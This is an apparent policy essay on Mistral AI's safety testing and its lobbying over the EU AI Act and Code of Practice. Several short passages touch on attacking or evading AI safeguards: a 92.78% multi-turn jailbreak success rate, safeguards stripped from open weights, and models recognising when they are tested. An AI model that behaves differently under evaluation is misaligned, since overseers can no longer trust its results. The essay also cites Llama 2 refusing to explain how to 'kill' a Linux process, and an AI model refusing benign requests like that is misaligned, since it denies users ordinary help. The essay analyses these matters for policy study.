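Some critics of the EU's model rules object to the choice of risks they name. Responding to the first draft of the Code, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, said its list of risks favoured "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood" over documented harms to fundamental rights (CDT, 2024). A few months later, Hugging Face complained in its *EU AI Act* (2025) comments that the third draft enshrined "two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk" while weakening transparency. It also worried about the effect on smaller organisations.

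One reply is that nobody can document a catastrophe before the first one happens, but a capability test can produce evidence beforehand. Such tests work well for biological weapons, where testers can measure how much a model helps with particular steps, but less well for loss of control, where it is harder to say what a failed test would look like. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control out of their framework because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases the risk. The Code requires every developer in the upper tier to assess it.

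The worry about smaller organisations is less persuasive because the safety section of the *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) covers only the upper tier. For developers in that tier, *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) proposes that regulators choose the least burdensome of several equally effective tests. It also lists determining which tests are equally effective as an open research problem.

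Gomes argues that such rules miss people who strip a model's safeguards, because doing so takes too little computing to trigger a provider's duties under EU guidelines. Gomes would rather put controls into the chips that run the models, and warns that restricting open models will push users towards sources that nobody monitors. That is a good argument against a ban, but if the law doesn't cover the person who strips a model, the original developer's tests become more important.

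### Where the two camps disagree on the facts

The first disagreement is about how capable Mistral's models are. If they trail other models that anyone can download, releasing them adds little risk and light testing is enough. Mensch has conceded that Mistral does not have the best language models, which supports the case for light testing. His claim to the French parliament that Mistral's models could find every flaw publicly credited to Anthropic's Mythos weakens that case. Mistral cannot use the Mythos claim to win customers and then avoid tests on the grounds that its models are behind.

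Mensch doubts that anyone can judge a model apart from its use. The critics point to gpt-oss, which OpenAI tested without any particular product in view. Those tests produced a usable result, which favoured release. Some tests are less informative. *Death by a Thousand Prompts* (2025) reports that 92.78% of multi-turn attacks on Mistral Large 2 succeeded, which shows that its safeguards performed poorly but doesn't measure what an attacker would gain. Tse and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so a reassuring result may be wrong.

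Finally, Mistral and its critics disagree about who can act on a bad result, and the answer may depend on the hazard. The letter that Mistral signed argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to find and fix weaknesses. This is plausible for software, since a company can install a patch within days. Amodei fears that biology is different because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences would take years. In that case, a warning to hospitals or application makers would come too late, and only the developer could act on the result, by not publishing the weights.

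## Three explanations of what Mistral tests

Mistral and its critics argue about who should test a model, but hardly anybody has written about why Mistral runs the tests it does. European governments may have determined what it tests through the laws they pass and the software they buy. The safety community may have supplied the ideas, which then reached Mistral through summit declarations and codes. Or Mistral may test what its customers ask about, and may have tested little else while its models were behind the leading ones.

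### Industrial politics

On this explanation, governments wanted a European AI champion and treated Mistral as one. The lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) argues that Mistral and the German start-up Aleph Alpha used their access to the French and German governments to weaken the AI Act's rules for models. Wang (2025), in *The Dynamics of Regulatory Decision-Making for General Purpose AI*, an undergraduate thesis at Peking University, also credits European start-ups with the change. Wang attributes their success to better access, more credible information and values closer to the EU's own. The underlying fear of losing ground to other countries is much older than Mistral. AI Now Institute's *Reorienting European AI and Innovation Policy* (2024) finds it in the 1970s and 1980s, when Europeans worried about Japan and the United States.

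These works explain the law and the politics behind it but not what Mistral tests, so the step from one to the other is a reconstruction. A government that wants a champion writes duties the champion can accept, which would account for light testing in the early years. Later the same government invests in the company and buys its software, which gives it its own reasons to check that the software is sound. Mensch wants more of this relationship. In Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*, he calls public procurement "a tool we've always been afraid to use in Europe". When Mistral previewed Mistral Large 4 in October 2026, it named state authorities among the groups red-teaming the model.

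This explanation fits both the early quiet and the later activity, but it would fit almost any outcome, because light duties would count as evidence of favouritism and heavy ones as evidence of state control. It is worth checking only if it is narrowed to the claim that Mistral tests what a law or public body requires and does little more.

### Safety-community norms

Several leading laboratories have written safety frameworks, which are policies that set out the severe risks a developer tests for, which results would be unacceptable and what it would do in response. In the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (UK and Republic of Korea governments, 2024), sixteen companies including Mistral promised to publish one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) describes how the idea then entered law. The EU's Code of Practice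 requires signatories to give the AI Office a framework, and California's SB-53 law requires large developers to publish theirs.

In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos, a co-author of that study, treats the Code's "safety and security frameworks" as the laboratories' own policies under a new name. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) lists Yoshua Bengio, an AI researcher prominent in discussions of severe risks, among the chairs. METR (2025) marked which parts of one framework derive from the Code, which from SB-53 and which from neither. A compliance officer could work from such a document without meeting anyone from the safety community.

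Nobody seems to have proposed this explanation in print, so it is an inference. The best evidence for it is the Code's unusual list of risks, which includes loss of human control over AI. A bank is unlikely to ask its chatbot supplier about that risk, and Article 55 of the AI Act does not explicitly require testing for it. If Mistral tests for it, the safety community is the most obvious candidate for the source of the idea.

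"Safety community" is a loose label, though. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) points out that companies, including some of Mistral's competitors, developed many safety practices themselves. The Code's safety chapter also went through several drafts with feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Mistral could also respond to the norms by writing a framework that changes its testing very little. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and the median score was 18%. Most of the frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major decisions such as pausing development.

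### Customers and capability

Mensch himself holds part of this view, since he expects customer pressure to make models safer. Another part comes from the marginal-risk argument for testing trailing models lightly. But that argument is about what a developer should do, and nobody seems to have combined the two ideas to explain what Mistral has done.

Mistral's products fit the account well. SiliconANGLE's *Mistral introduces Shieldstral to provide lightweight policy-aware moderation for AI models* (2026) describes a small model that checks content against rules the developer writes in ordinary language, so the customer decides what counts as unsafe. In May 2026, The Star's *Mistral developing new AI model for banks lacking Mythos access* (2026) reported on a planned model for banks that could not get Anthropic's Mythos. Nolan's *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*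 (2026) describes a similar pitch to businesses worried about losing access to closed AI. When Mistral released Large 4's weights, it thanked its early-access customers and partners for their feedback. Orange Cyberdefense, the security arm of the French telecoms company Orange, planned to test the model in depth, according to LeMagIT's *Mistral ouvre les poids de Mistral Large 4* (2026).

Some of these buyers want a model that can find and exploit software flaws, so a high score on a cyber test can be a selling point as well as a safety warning. This makes cyber tests poor evidence for choosing between the explanations. Biology tests are more informative because, apart from a few drug companies and laboratories, customers have little reason to ask whether a model could help a novice grow a pathogen. A developer that runs such a test probably has a motive other than sales.

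Weak models help explain why a company did not test for mass harm, but they explain much less about why it started. Even when Mistral's models catch up, Mistral will run such a test only if someone asks for it or the company decides to do so itself.

### Who asked for the test and who designed it

If a restaurant checks the temperature of its fridge because an inspector is coming, the inspector is the trigger for the check, and the microbiologist who chose the safe temperature is the origin of its content. Both help explain the check, so there is no need to choose between them.

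The same distinction applies to Mistral. Suppose Mistral runs a virology test because the Act requires an assessment, and uses a design that a non-profit published. If industrial politics shaped that requirement, it helps to explain why Mistral ran a test at all, while safety-community norms explain why it chose that test.

*Teaching Process Tracing* (Collier 2011) sets out political scientist Sherry Zaks's scheme for how rival explanations relate to each other. They can be mutually exclusive, "coincident" (each contributes independently) or "congruent" (they interact to produce the outcome). In the virology case, industrial politics and safety-community norms are congruent, so proof of one would not count against the other. Customer demand and the law are competing explanations for the trigger, unless both created pressure for the same test.

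Mistral also makes some testing choices itself. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that developers still decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that no rule requires them to disclose these as decisions. Two companies could run the same benchmark under the same law, one for an afternoon and the other for a month, and who requested or designed the test would not explain the difference.

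### What each explanation predicts

| | Industrial politics | Safety-community norms | Customers and capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Near legal deadlines and public contracts | After summits and rival laboratories' publications, sometimes before any legal duty | Near product launches, with more testing as models approach the leaders |
| Content | What the law or a public body specifies | CBRN, cyber, loss of control and manipulation, with refusals removed and limits set in advance | Secure code, data leaks, moderation, reliable agents, and cyber skill as a selling point |
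| Audience | The AI Office and ministries | Outside evaluators and the public | Buyers, privately or through marketing |
| Staffing | Compliance and legal staff, and the roles the Code names | Specialists in dangerous capabilities, with some power to delay a release | Product-security engineers and partner companies |

Public buyers could fit under either customer demand or industrial politics. A ministry that wants secure code is acting like any other customer. If it uses state authority or a preference for European suppliers to get a test that a private bank could not get, its request counts as industrial politics.

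It is hard to tell from timing whether the law or a model's strength led a company to test, because the model that takes a company over the AI Act's compute threshold is often also its first model strong enough to be worth testing. A strong model below the threshold, or a weak one above it, would separate the two causes. Outsiders cannot easily find such a case at Mistral. The *Mistral Transparency Report*, from CRFM, a Stanford University centre that studies these models, found no disclosure of the training compute for Mistral Medium 3.

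The audience for a company's test results is weaker evidence of why it tests than it seems. A company may publish nothing if it answers mainly to the AI Office or shares results with customers under confidentiality agreements. Not publishing is some evidence that safety-community norms don't explain its testing, since those norms favour disclosure. But a company that publishes may only be complying with SB-53.

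*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), published by DG CNECT, the Commission's digital department, lists four responsibilities that the Code requires a developer to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. If the Code governs Mistral's testing, Mistral should have these roles, with budgets attached. The lack of a chief risk officer would be much weaker evidence than the lack of these roles, because the median company in Stelling and colleagues' study scored zero for having a dedicated executive risk officer, even though every company in the study had published a framework.

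### Evidence that could rule out or nearly prove an explanation

Process tracing is a method for finding the causes of an outcome in a single case. The researcher reconstructs what happened step by step and checks each piece of evidence against rival explanations. Mahoney divides the work into showing that one event happened, that another followed it, and that the first caused the second. Even the first two can be difficult to show in Mistral's case.

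A "hoop test" checks for evidence that must exist if an explanation is true. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, explains that failing a hoop test eliminates a hypothesis, but passing one does not confirm it. Suppose Mistral ran a virology test in June 2026, and a researcher later obtained all its earlier correspondence and meeting notes with customers. If customers prompted the test, one of them should have raised biological risks before June. If none did, it is very unlikely that customers prompted it. If a drug company did, the explanation survives but isn't confirmed, because the AI Office might have asked about the same risks that week.

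The researcher needs the complete records for this. That nobody has published a customer's request does not mean that no customer made one.

A "smoking-gun test" is a search for evidence that would be very hard to explain unless the hypothesis were true. A hypothetical example is a memo in which Mistral's head of research postpones a release because the AI Office has demanded a virology test, and adds that the team would not otherwise have run it. The memo would come close to proving that the law triggered the test, but it would not show who designed it. If the attached protocol came word for word from a non-profit's website, the test's content would have come from the safety community.

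Some invented probabilities show how differently the two tests behave. Start with each explanation at 50%.

- **The customer's request:** Suppose the researcher has a 95% chance of finding one if customers prompted the test, and a 40% chance if they did not. Finding a request raises the explanation to about 70%. Finding none cuts it to about 8%.
- **The memo:** Suppose the chance of finding it is 20% if the law was the trigger, because companies seldom release such things, and 1% if it was not. Finding the memo raises the explanation to about 95%, but failing to find it only lowers it to about 45%.

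Real evidence rarely fits neatly into one type. Collier uses a Sherlock Holmes story in which a horse trainer is found dead with a surgical knife on him. The knife nearly proves that he meant to injure the horse if such knives are extremely rare, but is only a mild clue if they are not. Similarly, a Mistral document that listed the Code's four risks in the Code's own words would be strong evidence of where the wording came from but weak evidence of why Mistral ran the tests.

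Executives' statements need the same care, because people give flattering reasons for their decisions. Collier's exercises discuss research on the "nuclear taboo", the idea that moral revulsion has kept the United States from using nuclear weapons since 1945. Some of the evidence for the taboo comes from officials who resented it and so had little reason to invent it. Similarly, if Mensch complained that a rule had forced Mistral to run a test, his complaint would be better evidence of why the company ran it than a press release about its commitment to safety.

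### Why one company cannot settle it

The claim that the AI Act made Mistral test implies that Mistral would not have run the same tests without the Act. Nobody can observe what Mistral would have tested without the Act, or if its founders had come from a laboratory with close ties to the safety community.

Other companies are an imperfect substitute. Cohere, a Canadian developer that also sells mainly to businesses, signed the Seoul commitments and published a framework. The framework scored 8%, the lowest in Stelling and colleagues' study. That score fits the idea that companies focused on business customers do the minimum on catastrophic risk. But Cohere differs from Mistral in many other ways, and the study scored written commitments, which may not match what a company does. There is also no good comparison group outside the law, because the Act's duties apply to American developers that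 offer their models in Europe.

Comparing dates across the industry also doesn't distinguish the three explanations. The second update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* counted at least 12 companies that had published or announced frameworks, more than half of which were announced in 2025. All three explanations predict this increase, because that year the Seoul deadline passed, the EU duties began and models became more capable.

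Wang (2026), in a paper on the philosophy of process tracing, offers a partial way to tell the explanations apart. Different causes can produce the same general outcome but tend to give it different features, so a researcher can examine the outcome itself for evidence of its cause. For Mistral, the relevant features are which hazards it tested, whether testers removed the model's refusals, who saw the results and whether any result could have stopped the release.

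Even very good evidence might not show what Mistral would have done without a particular demand. If the AI Office and a large customer had both written to insist on the same cyber test, a researcher might find both letters, but either letter alone would have been enough for Mistral to run the test.

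## What Mistral lobbied for and how far the AI Act changed

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to require every developer of a foundation model to test it for foreseeable risks. The AI Act that entered into force in August 2024 requires such testing only for the most powerful models. Mistral, which was two months old when Parliament voted, campaigned against rules for models, and its critics hold it largely responsible for the change.

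Mistral had remarkable access to ministers, but the final AI Act was not the law it had asked for. In 2025 the company joined a call for a two-year pause, yet the Act's rules for AI models took effect on schedule.

### Parliament's position

The Commission's first draft, from April 2021, sorted AI systems by intended use, which did not suit models with no particular use. After ChatGPT appeared, Parliament decided to regulate the models directly. As Wang recounts, its position of 14 June 2023 gave foundation models heavier duties than other general-purpose AI. But it did not divide foundation models into tiers. Bommasani, Hau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Foundation Models under the EU AI Act* that Parliament treated all providers equally, so a start-up would have had the same duties as Google.

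Article 28b of Parliament's text required developers to show, through design, testing and analysis, that they had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law. It mentioned independent experts as one suitable method but did not require them, and it did not name biological weapons or cyberattacks. Models published under an open-source licence were not exempt, which mattered a great deal to Mistral because it planned to publish most of its models.

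### Cédric O and Mistral's access to governments

Mistral's best-connected advocate was Cédric O, France's secretary of state for digital affairs until May 2022. According to the transcript of his sworn testimony to a parliamentary inquiry, the Assemblée nationale's *Audition, ouverte à la presse, de M. Cédric O* (2026), he became a co-founder and shareholder of Mistral in April 2023, through his consulting company, and advised it on public affairs until February 2024. In the summer of 2023 Mistral opened a lobbying office in Brussels and put O in charge of EU relations, according to Social Europe's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act*.

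O had changed his mind about regulation, or at least what he said about it publicly. In 2022, while still in government, he told a conference in New York that "we need more regulation", even if Europe ended up with a different framework from America's. A year later he helped start an open letter in which about 150 European companies warned that the AI Act would damage Europe's competitiveness and technological sovereignty. In October 2023 Sifted published an interview, which Wang cites, with his warning that the Act "could kill our company" in the headline.

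Corporate Europe Observatory treats this as a classic revolving door. It notes that France's transparency authority had restricted O's lobbying of former colleagues and his ownership of tech shares. It also notes that his Mistral shares had reportedly earned him €23 million and that French senators criticised the conflict of interest, but it reports no finding that he broke the rules. O may also have believed his own arguments. At the 2026 hearing, more than two years after his advisory role ended, he argued that regulation always arrives too late and that Europe cannot defend its values without its own technology companies.

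Mistral also had direct access to EU and French policymakers. With 22 employees, it got a meeting with Roberto Viola, the head of the Commission's digital department, in July 2023. It held three closed meetings with members of the European Parliament in October, mainly about open-source AI. President Macron invited Mistral and another French start-up, Dust, to dinner at the Élysée. Prime Minister Élisabeth Borne put Mensch and O on her advisory committee on generative AI, alongside Google, Meta and Renault.

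In Germany, the start-up Aleph Alpha met ministers and state secretaries 12 times between June and November 2023. Its founder also attended a cabinet retreat. In lobbying papers obtained by the German watchdog LobbyControl, the company called for rules on AI applications but not on AI models.

Mistral's own demands are harder to establish, because Mensch took two different positions within about a week. According to Wang, in an interview published on 9 November he objected to disclosing training data and wanted regulators to concentrate on the most powerful models. On 16 November, in the statement comparing models to the C language that Willison quoted, he opposed any change to the regulatory framework. Only the first position leaves room for a law much like the one the EU passed.

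### The revolt of November 2023

Negotiators were already moving away from the uniform duties Parliament had proposed before France openly objected. On 17 October, Spain, which then chaired the Council of member states, proposed stricter rules for a special class of highly capable foundation models. Later that month, French, German and Italian officials met technology companies to discuss industrial cooperation. Germany's economy minister, Robert Habeck, called for "innovation-friendly regulation" after the meeting.

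At a meeting of member states on 9 November, the three countries opposed any binding rules for foundation models. France and Germany argued that such rules would hurt home-grown companies such as Mistral. According to IAPP's *After unexpected roadblock, AI Act negotiations move forward under pressure*, Parliament's negotiators ended a meeting early over the dispute. Kai Zenner, an adviser to a German member of the European Parliament, said that as they left the room he would have given the law a 0% or 10% chance of passing.

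Italy, France and Germany then set out their alternative in *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), a "non-paper" (EU jargon for an informal statement of position). They wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such", and proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" for foundation models.

The mandatory part was a model card, a document describing how a model works, what it can do and where its limits are. The governments suggested that a card might include, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, the results of studies on bias, and "red-teaming for security assessment". A new governance body could check the cards. There would be no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules and failed to correct the problem, the EU could introduce penalties after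 an observation period and an impact assessment.

This was a weak testing regime. The governments did not say which hazards a developer should test for or what result would be too dangerous. They mentioned red-teaming only as an example, so a developer that had done none could probably have left it out.

Parliament reacted badly to the paper. A parliamentary official told Euractiv, "This is a declaration of war" (*France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models*, 2023).

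A compromise text followed within days. According to Wang, it included model cards but kept a stricter tier for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Negotiators lowered that threshold to 10^25 in the last round of talks, which ended on 9 December. The change, which extended the stricter tier to models trained with a tenth as much computing, went against Mistral's interests.

The company got more of what it wanted on openness. On the day of the deal, Deutsch (2023) reported in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT* that the basic transparency duties would not apply to free, open-source models.

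### The four texts compared

| | Parliament, June 2023 | Three-country paper, November 2023 | Mistral, October–November 2023 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | All foundation models, with equal duties | All foundation models, with no tiers | None, or only the most powerful | All general-purpose models, with extra duties for those with systemic risk |
| Risk testing | Required for foreseeable risks | Red-teaming results as a possible entry in a model card | Left to the makers of applications | Evaluation and adversarial testing, upper tier only |
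| Outside checks | Independent experts suggested | A governance body could check model cards | Pressure from application makers | The AI Office can demand documents and evaluate models |
| Training data | Summary of copyrighted material | Not mentioned | No forced disclosure | Public summary of training content |
| Open models | No exemption | Not mentioned | Freedom to publish | Partial exemption, lower tier only |
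| Maximum fine | 2% of worldwide turnover or €10 million | None at first | No fines for models as such | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The duty to test for risks survived, but for far fewer models. Parliament's version would have covered even Mistral 7B, with its 7 billion parameters. To reach the final Act's threshold, a model of that size would have to train on about

10^25 ÷ (6 × 7 × 10^9) ≈ 2.4 × 10^14 tokens,

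or 240 trillion, which is far more than it would make sense to use on such a small model. For most of Mistral's range, then, the legal duty to test for severe risks disappeared. Verfassungsblog criticised this at the time, calling the minimum duties "extremely weak" and pointing out that developers were learning to build more capable models at smaller sizes.

For the largest models, the final Act is in some ways tougher than Parliament's text. It specifies adversarial testing and serious-incident reporting, and it raises the maximum fines. Corporate Europe Observatory writes that "only a set of transparency rules remains", but adds that models above the compute threshold face higher obligations. Those obligations include nearly everything in the Act that bears on catastrophic risk. The watchdog has a stronger case on fundamental rights, because ordinary models lost the checks that Parliament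 wanted, although developers of models above the threshold must still consider fundamental rights as part of systemic risk.

The final Act also put less weight on public disclosure than Parliament had. Bommasani and colleagues counted 25 requirements for general-purpose models in the Act and found that only one, the summary of training data, makes developers disclose anything to the public. The Act gives independent auditors no right to access models, though the same researchers had proposed one in December 2023.

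When negotiators reached their deal, the usual view was that only GPT-4 and perhaps one or two other models were above the threshold for the upper tier. By August 2024, estimates from the research group Epoch put eight models from seven developers above it, including Mistral Large. If those estimates are right, Mistral had a model in the upper tier before the Act entered into force. That model would probably have fallen below the November threshold of 10^26.

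### How much Mistral changed

Corporate Europe Observatory says that lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha "tipped the scales". Wang reaches a similar conclusion in a thesis on the Act's drafting. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had lobbied heavily before June 2023, but Parliament still made its text stricter. Lawmakers gave way only after the two European start-ups joined the lobbying.

Wang considers three reasons why small companies might have succeeded where much larger ones failed. The evidence is strongest for their privileged access to the French and German governments. Their arguments do not explain their success, since American companies also warned that strict rules would hurt European innovation. Lawmakers may have trusted European companies more, but Wang admits that the evidence for this is indirect.

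The timing is weaker evidence of Mistral's influence than it seems. Until June 2023, Parliament was writing its own position. After that, it had to agree on a law with the member states, whose governments had adopted a softer text in December 2022, four months before Mistral existed. Parliament had deleted some of the exemptions in that text, so some of the "weakening" in late 2023 was Parliament restoring them.

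The two accounts are also not independent, because Wang relies heavily on Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner organisations for information about the start-ups' access to ministers. Wang also infers that American companies had no comparable access to national governments, because there are few public records of such meetings. One of the few records is of Google inviting French politicians and officials to a lunch in June 2023. But private conversations with ministers often leave no public record.

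Stanislas Polu, who founded Dust, wrote in a much-quoted remark about the French government's openness that he had been able to say something one week and see the highest level of the state make an announcement based on it the next. He wrote this in mid-June 2023, five months before the three-country paper, and he did not work for Mistral. The remark is good evidence that Macron listened to French start-ups, but not that Mistral wrote France's position on the AI Act.

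The wording of the three-country paper resembles Mensch's, as both insist that rules should cover applications instead of the technology. This would be much better evidence of Mistral's influence if Mistral had been the only one making the argument, but Aleph Alpha made it too, and Google (2023) made part of it. In an October paper, Google urged the EU to confine its rules on general-purpose AI to systems in high-risk applications, and to set up a separate code of practice for developers of the most advanced models. The governments also cited their own sources for codes of conduct, including the G7's work on AI and an article already in the draft Act.

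The final Act looks more like a Microsoft proposal. According to Wang, Microsoft recommended on 13 October 2023 using a compute threshold to identify advanced foundation models for stricter rules. Google opposed such thresholds, and the three governments opposed having two tiers at all. The EU adopted both the threshold and the tiers, which fits poorly with Wang's conclusion that the large American companies failed to get their main demands into the law.

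France and Germany also had their own reasons to want light rules. In April 2023, the month Mistral was founded, officials at Germany's economy ministry recommended making the ministry "visible" in AI because the subject was getting so much press coverage. The Commission's notes for its July meeting with Mistral recorded that 73% of foundation models came from the United States and 15% from China. After the December deal, Macron voiced doubts about it in a speech in Toulouse and named Mistral, according to DailyAI's *The rise of the French AI startup, Mistral*. Italy also signed the joint paper, though Corporate Europe Observatory names no Italian company with access like Mistral's.

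A company can influence a law without lobbying. If Mensch and O had never met a minister, French officials could still have argued that the Act would crush a promising start-up in Paris, which would be industrial politics rather than successful lobbying by Mistral.

Mistral probably strengthened a position that the French government was already inclined to take, and France's resistance probably helped keep the duties on ordinary models light. The open-source exemption is another plausible result of its lobbying, since Mistral had discussed open-source rules with members of Parliament that October, but an alliance of mostly American software companies wanted it too. It is hard to be more precise because, according to Wang, EU limits on access to documents left weak points in the causal chain. An official's notes showing that France changed a particular demand after talking to Mistral would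 be much stronger evidence than another list of meetings.

### The Microsoft partnership

In February 2024, before Parliament's final vote on the Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft. According to TIME, Microsoft's customers would get access to Mistral's models, and Mistral would get access to Microsoft's computing resources. Microsoft also invested €15 million, less than 1% of Mistral's $2 billion valuation the previous December.

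Critics cared more about the timing of the investment than its size. MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* reported that Mistral was negotiating the partnership while "lobbying fiercely" to soften the rules. Mistral had told governments that strict rules would prevent Europe from building an alternative to the American companies, so policymakers who thought they were protecting an independent European rival would surely have wanted to know about its talks with Microsoft.

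The journalist Luca Bertuzzi raised the suspicion that Mistral was doing the "dirty work" for the big American companies. He said many people involved in the negotiations had noticed those companies lobbying less towards the end. Green members of the European Parliament asked the Commission to examine whether Microsoft had used Mistral as a front, in breach of the rules on lobbying transparency. The Commission said it would look at the two companies' partnership under competition law.

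The overlap in timing does not show that Microsoft directed Mistral's lobbying. Microsoft's October paper counts against the idea, because it accepted stricter rules for advanced models while Mensch was saying that models needed no new rules. The American lobbying may also have been quieter for a simpler reason. By then, according to Wang, most of the large companies had stopped fighting regulation as such and were arguing about where to set the thresholds. Microsoft could still have benefited from Mistral's campaign without asking for it.

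Corporate Europe Observatory prints no reply from Mistral to the charge that it acted as a front, but it quotes Mensch telling Le Monde that "in its final form, the AI Act is perfectly manageable for us". Four months earlier, O had warned that the Act could kill the company. The text had changed in between, but the contrast suggests that Mistral won a good deal, that O had exaggerated the danger, or both.

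### The Code of Practice and the call for a pause

The Act left the details of testing to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted between 2024 and July 2025. For catastrophic risk, lobbying over the Code could matter more than the 2023 lobbying over the Act, because negotiators had settled which models need testing but the drafters were still deciding which hazards developers should test for and how.

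The main complaint about lobbying at this stage concerned American companies. *Coded for Privileged Access*, by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, accused large technology companies of weakening the Code. It said these companies "enjoyed structural advantages from early on in the process", according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. Mistral does not seem to have published comments on the drafts, but it may well have submitted some, since model providers could give feedback. By March 2025, Mensch was calling the Act workable, Bertuzzi reported.

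Four months later, Mistral joined calls for a delay. On 3 July 2025, the day after EU officials presented the final draft of the Code to companies, more than 45 business leaders published an open letter asking for a two-year "clock stop". Sifted's *Mistral, Black Forest Labs join calls to pause AI Act* (2025) reports that the pause would cover the duties for general-purpose models, due to apply that August, and the rules for high-risk systems, due in August 2026. The signatories belonged to the EU AI Champions Initiative, a coalition assembled by the American investment firm General Catalyst, a Mistral shareholder. MLex's *Mistral, Airbus, ASML join calls to delay EU AI Act* (2025) reports that two major European industrial companies, Airbus and ASML, also signed.

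The signatories' complaint was reasonable, because the Code was due by 2 May and companies were seeing the final draft a month before the duties began. The Commission itself had said in June that it was open to a pause if the compliance tools were not ready. But a pause would also have meant two more years with no law requiring Mistral to test its most powerful models for systemic risk.

It is not clear that the signatories objected to testing. In their letter, they complained of "unclear, overlapping and increasingly complex EU regulations". Hugo Weber of Mirakl, a French software company that builds on other companies' models and whose founder also signed, told Sifted that his firm was comfortable with 90% of the Act. He wanted a clearer line between companies that provide an AI system and those that only deploy one, and more consistent interpretation across the 27 member states.

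The Commission did not delay the rules for models, and Mistral signed the Code. Those who had asked for a delay got part of what they wanted a year later, when the Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk rules but not the rules for models.

This failure helps explain the result in 2023. By 2025 Mistral was a bigger company and had the support of Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz and Lufthansa, but it still could not get the duties for models postponed. In 2023 the law was unfinished, and three large governments could hold up the negotiations. In 2025 the duties were already law, and postponing them would have required an amendment. Mistral's influence seems to have depended heavily on governments that were willing and able to block a draft law.

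### Mistral's requests in 2026

On 11 August 2026 Mistral entered Germany's register of lobbyists. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) lists five people who lobby for the company, including Mensch and a former head of office for a member of the German parliament. The entry names one bill, Germany's implementation of the AI Act, which Mistral wants to be light on bureaucracy and friendly to innovation. A lighter bill could matter to Mistral's customers but would do little to change catastrophic-risk testing, because the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models.

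Mistral AI's policy playbook bears more directly on model rules. Besides clearer duties and thresholds, the company wants developers of general-purpose models to have access to EU regulatory sandboxes, where companies try out products under a regulator's supervision. It also wants to extend real-world testing beyond high-risk systems. Such testing could help officials spot a model's dangers early, though Mistral presents it as a way to help companies bring products to market. The company also proposes exempting companies from a requirement if they already meet an equivalent one under another law. Whether that would reduce safety testing depends on what regulators accept as equivalent.

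Some of Mistral's proposals would add rules for models. It wants large AI providers to include environmental assessments in the technical documentation that the Act already requires. It also proposes requiring companies that train models in the EU above a set amount of compute to use certified European infrastructure, particularly for the public sector and critical uses. In 2023 Mensch argued that nobody could regulate an engine without knowing its use. A compute threshold applies to models regardless of their use, and Mistral now proposes one that would direct business to European suppliers.

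## What Mistral and outsiders tested from 2023 to mid-2026

Mistral released models quickly while it argued over the AI Act. The *Models* page on its AI Governance Hub, a website of technical documents, lists about 40 model families from before Large 4. The papers and announcements for six of the main releases contain little about safety.

| Release | Document | Safety results in it |
|---|---|---|
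| Mistral 7B, September 2023 | Paper, October 2023 | Refusals on 175 unsafe prompts, and accuracy as a content moderator |
| Mixtral 8x7B, December 2023 | Paper, January 2024 | Two social-bias benchmarks |
| Pixtral 12B, September 2024 | Paper, October 2024 | None |
| Magistral, June 2025 | Paper, June 2025 | None |
| Mistral Large 3, December 2025 | Announcement | None, but a pointer to documentation on the Hub |
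| Mistral Small 4, March 2026 | Announcement | None, but the same pointer |

None of the six documents contains a dangerous-capability test. Mistral also wrote other documents, including separate announcements for Large 2 and Medium 3 and technical documentation on the Hub for each family. It may also have run tests that it never published.

### Mistral 7B and its optional guardrails

Mistral released the weights of Mistral 7B in September 2023 without any safety results, which Röttger criticized. The model's refusals were also inconsistent. 404 Media found that it declined one question about violence against women but answered a very similar one in detail.

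A month later, *Mistral 7B* (Jiang, Sablayrolles et al., 2023) reported that the model had refused all 175 unsafe prompts in a test. Both findings can be right, because the perfect score depended on a system prompt, an instruction that an application's developer places before every conversation. Mistral's four-sentence prompt told the model, among other things, to avoid harmful content, but anyone who runs the weights can leave it out.

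The sample was also small. A model that refuses 98.3% of such prompts still has about a 5% chance of refusing all 175. The researchers describe the prompts only as "unsafe", so it is unclear whether any concerned weapons.

The paper "Mistral 7B" pays a lot of attention to refusals that annoy users. It compares how Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 2 responded when asked how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. With each company's system prompt switched on, Mistral 7B explained how, while Llama 2 declined on ethical grounds. The guardrail prompts also lowered Mistral 7B's score on MT-Bench, which rates conversations out of 10, from 6.84 with no system prompt to 6.58 with Mistral's and 6.38 with Llama 2's.

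Jiang and colleagues also used the model as a content moderator. It sorted text into "acceptable" or one of three harmful groups: illegal activities, hateful or violent content, and unqualified professional advice. They reported a precision of 99.4% and a recall of 95.6% for identifying acceptable text. Given 1,000 acceptable and 1,000 harmful texts, the model would wrongly block about 44 of the acceptable ones and let through about 6 of the harmful ones.

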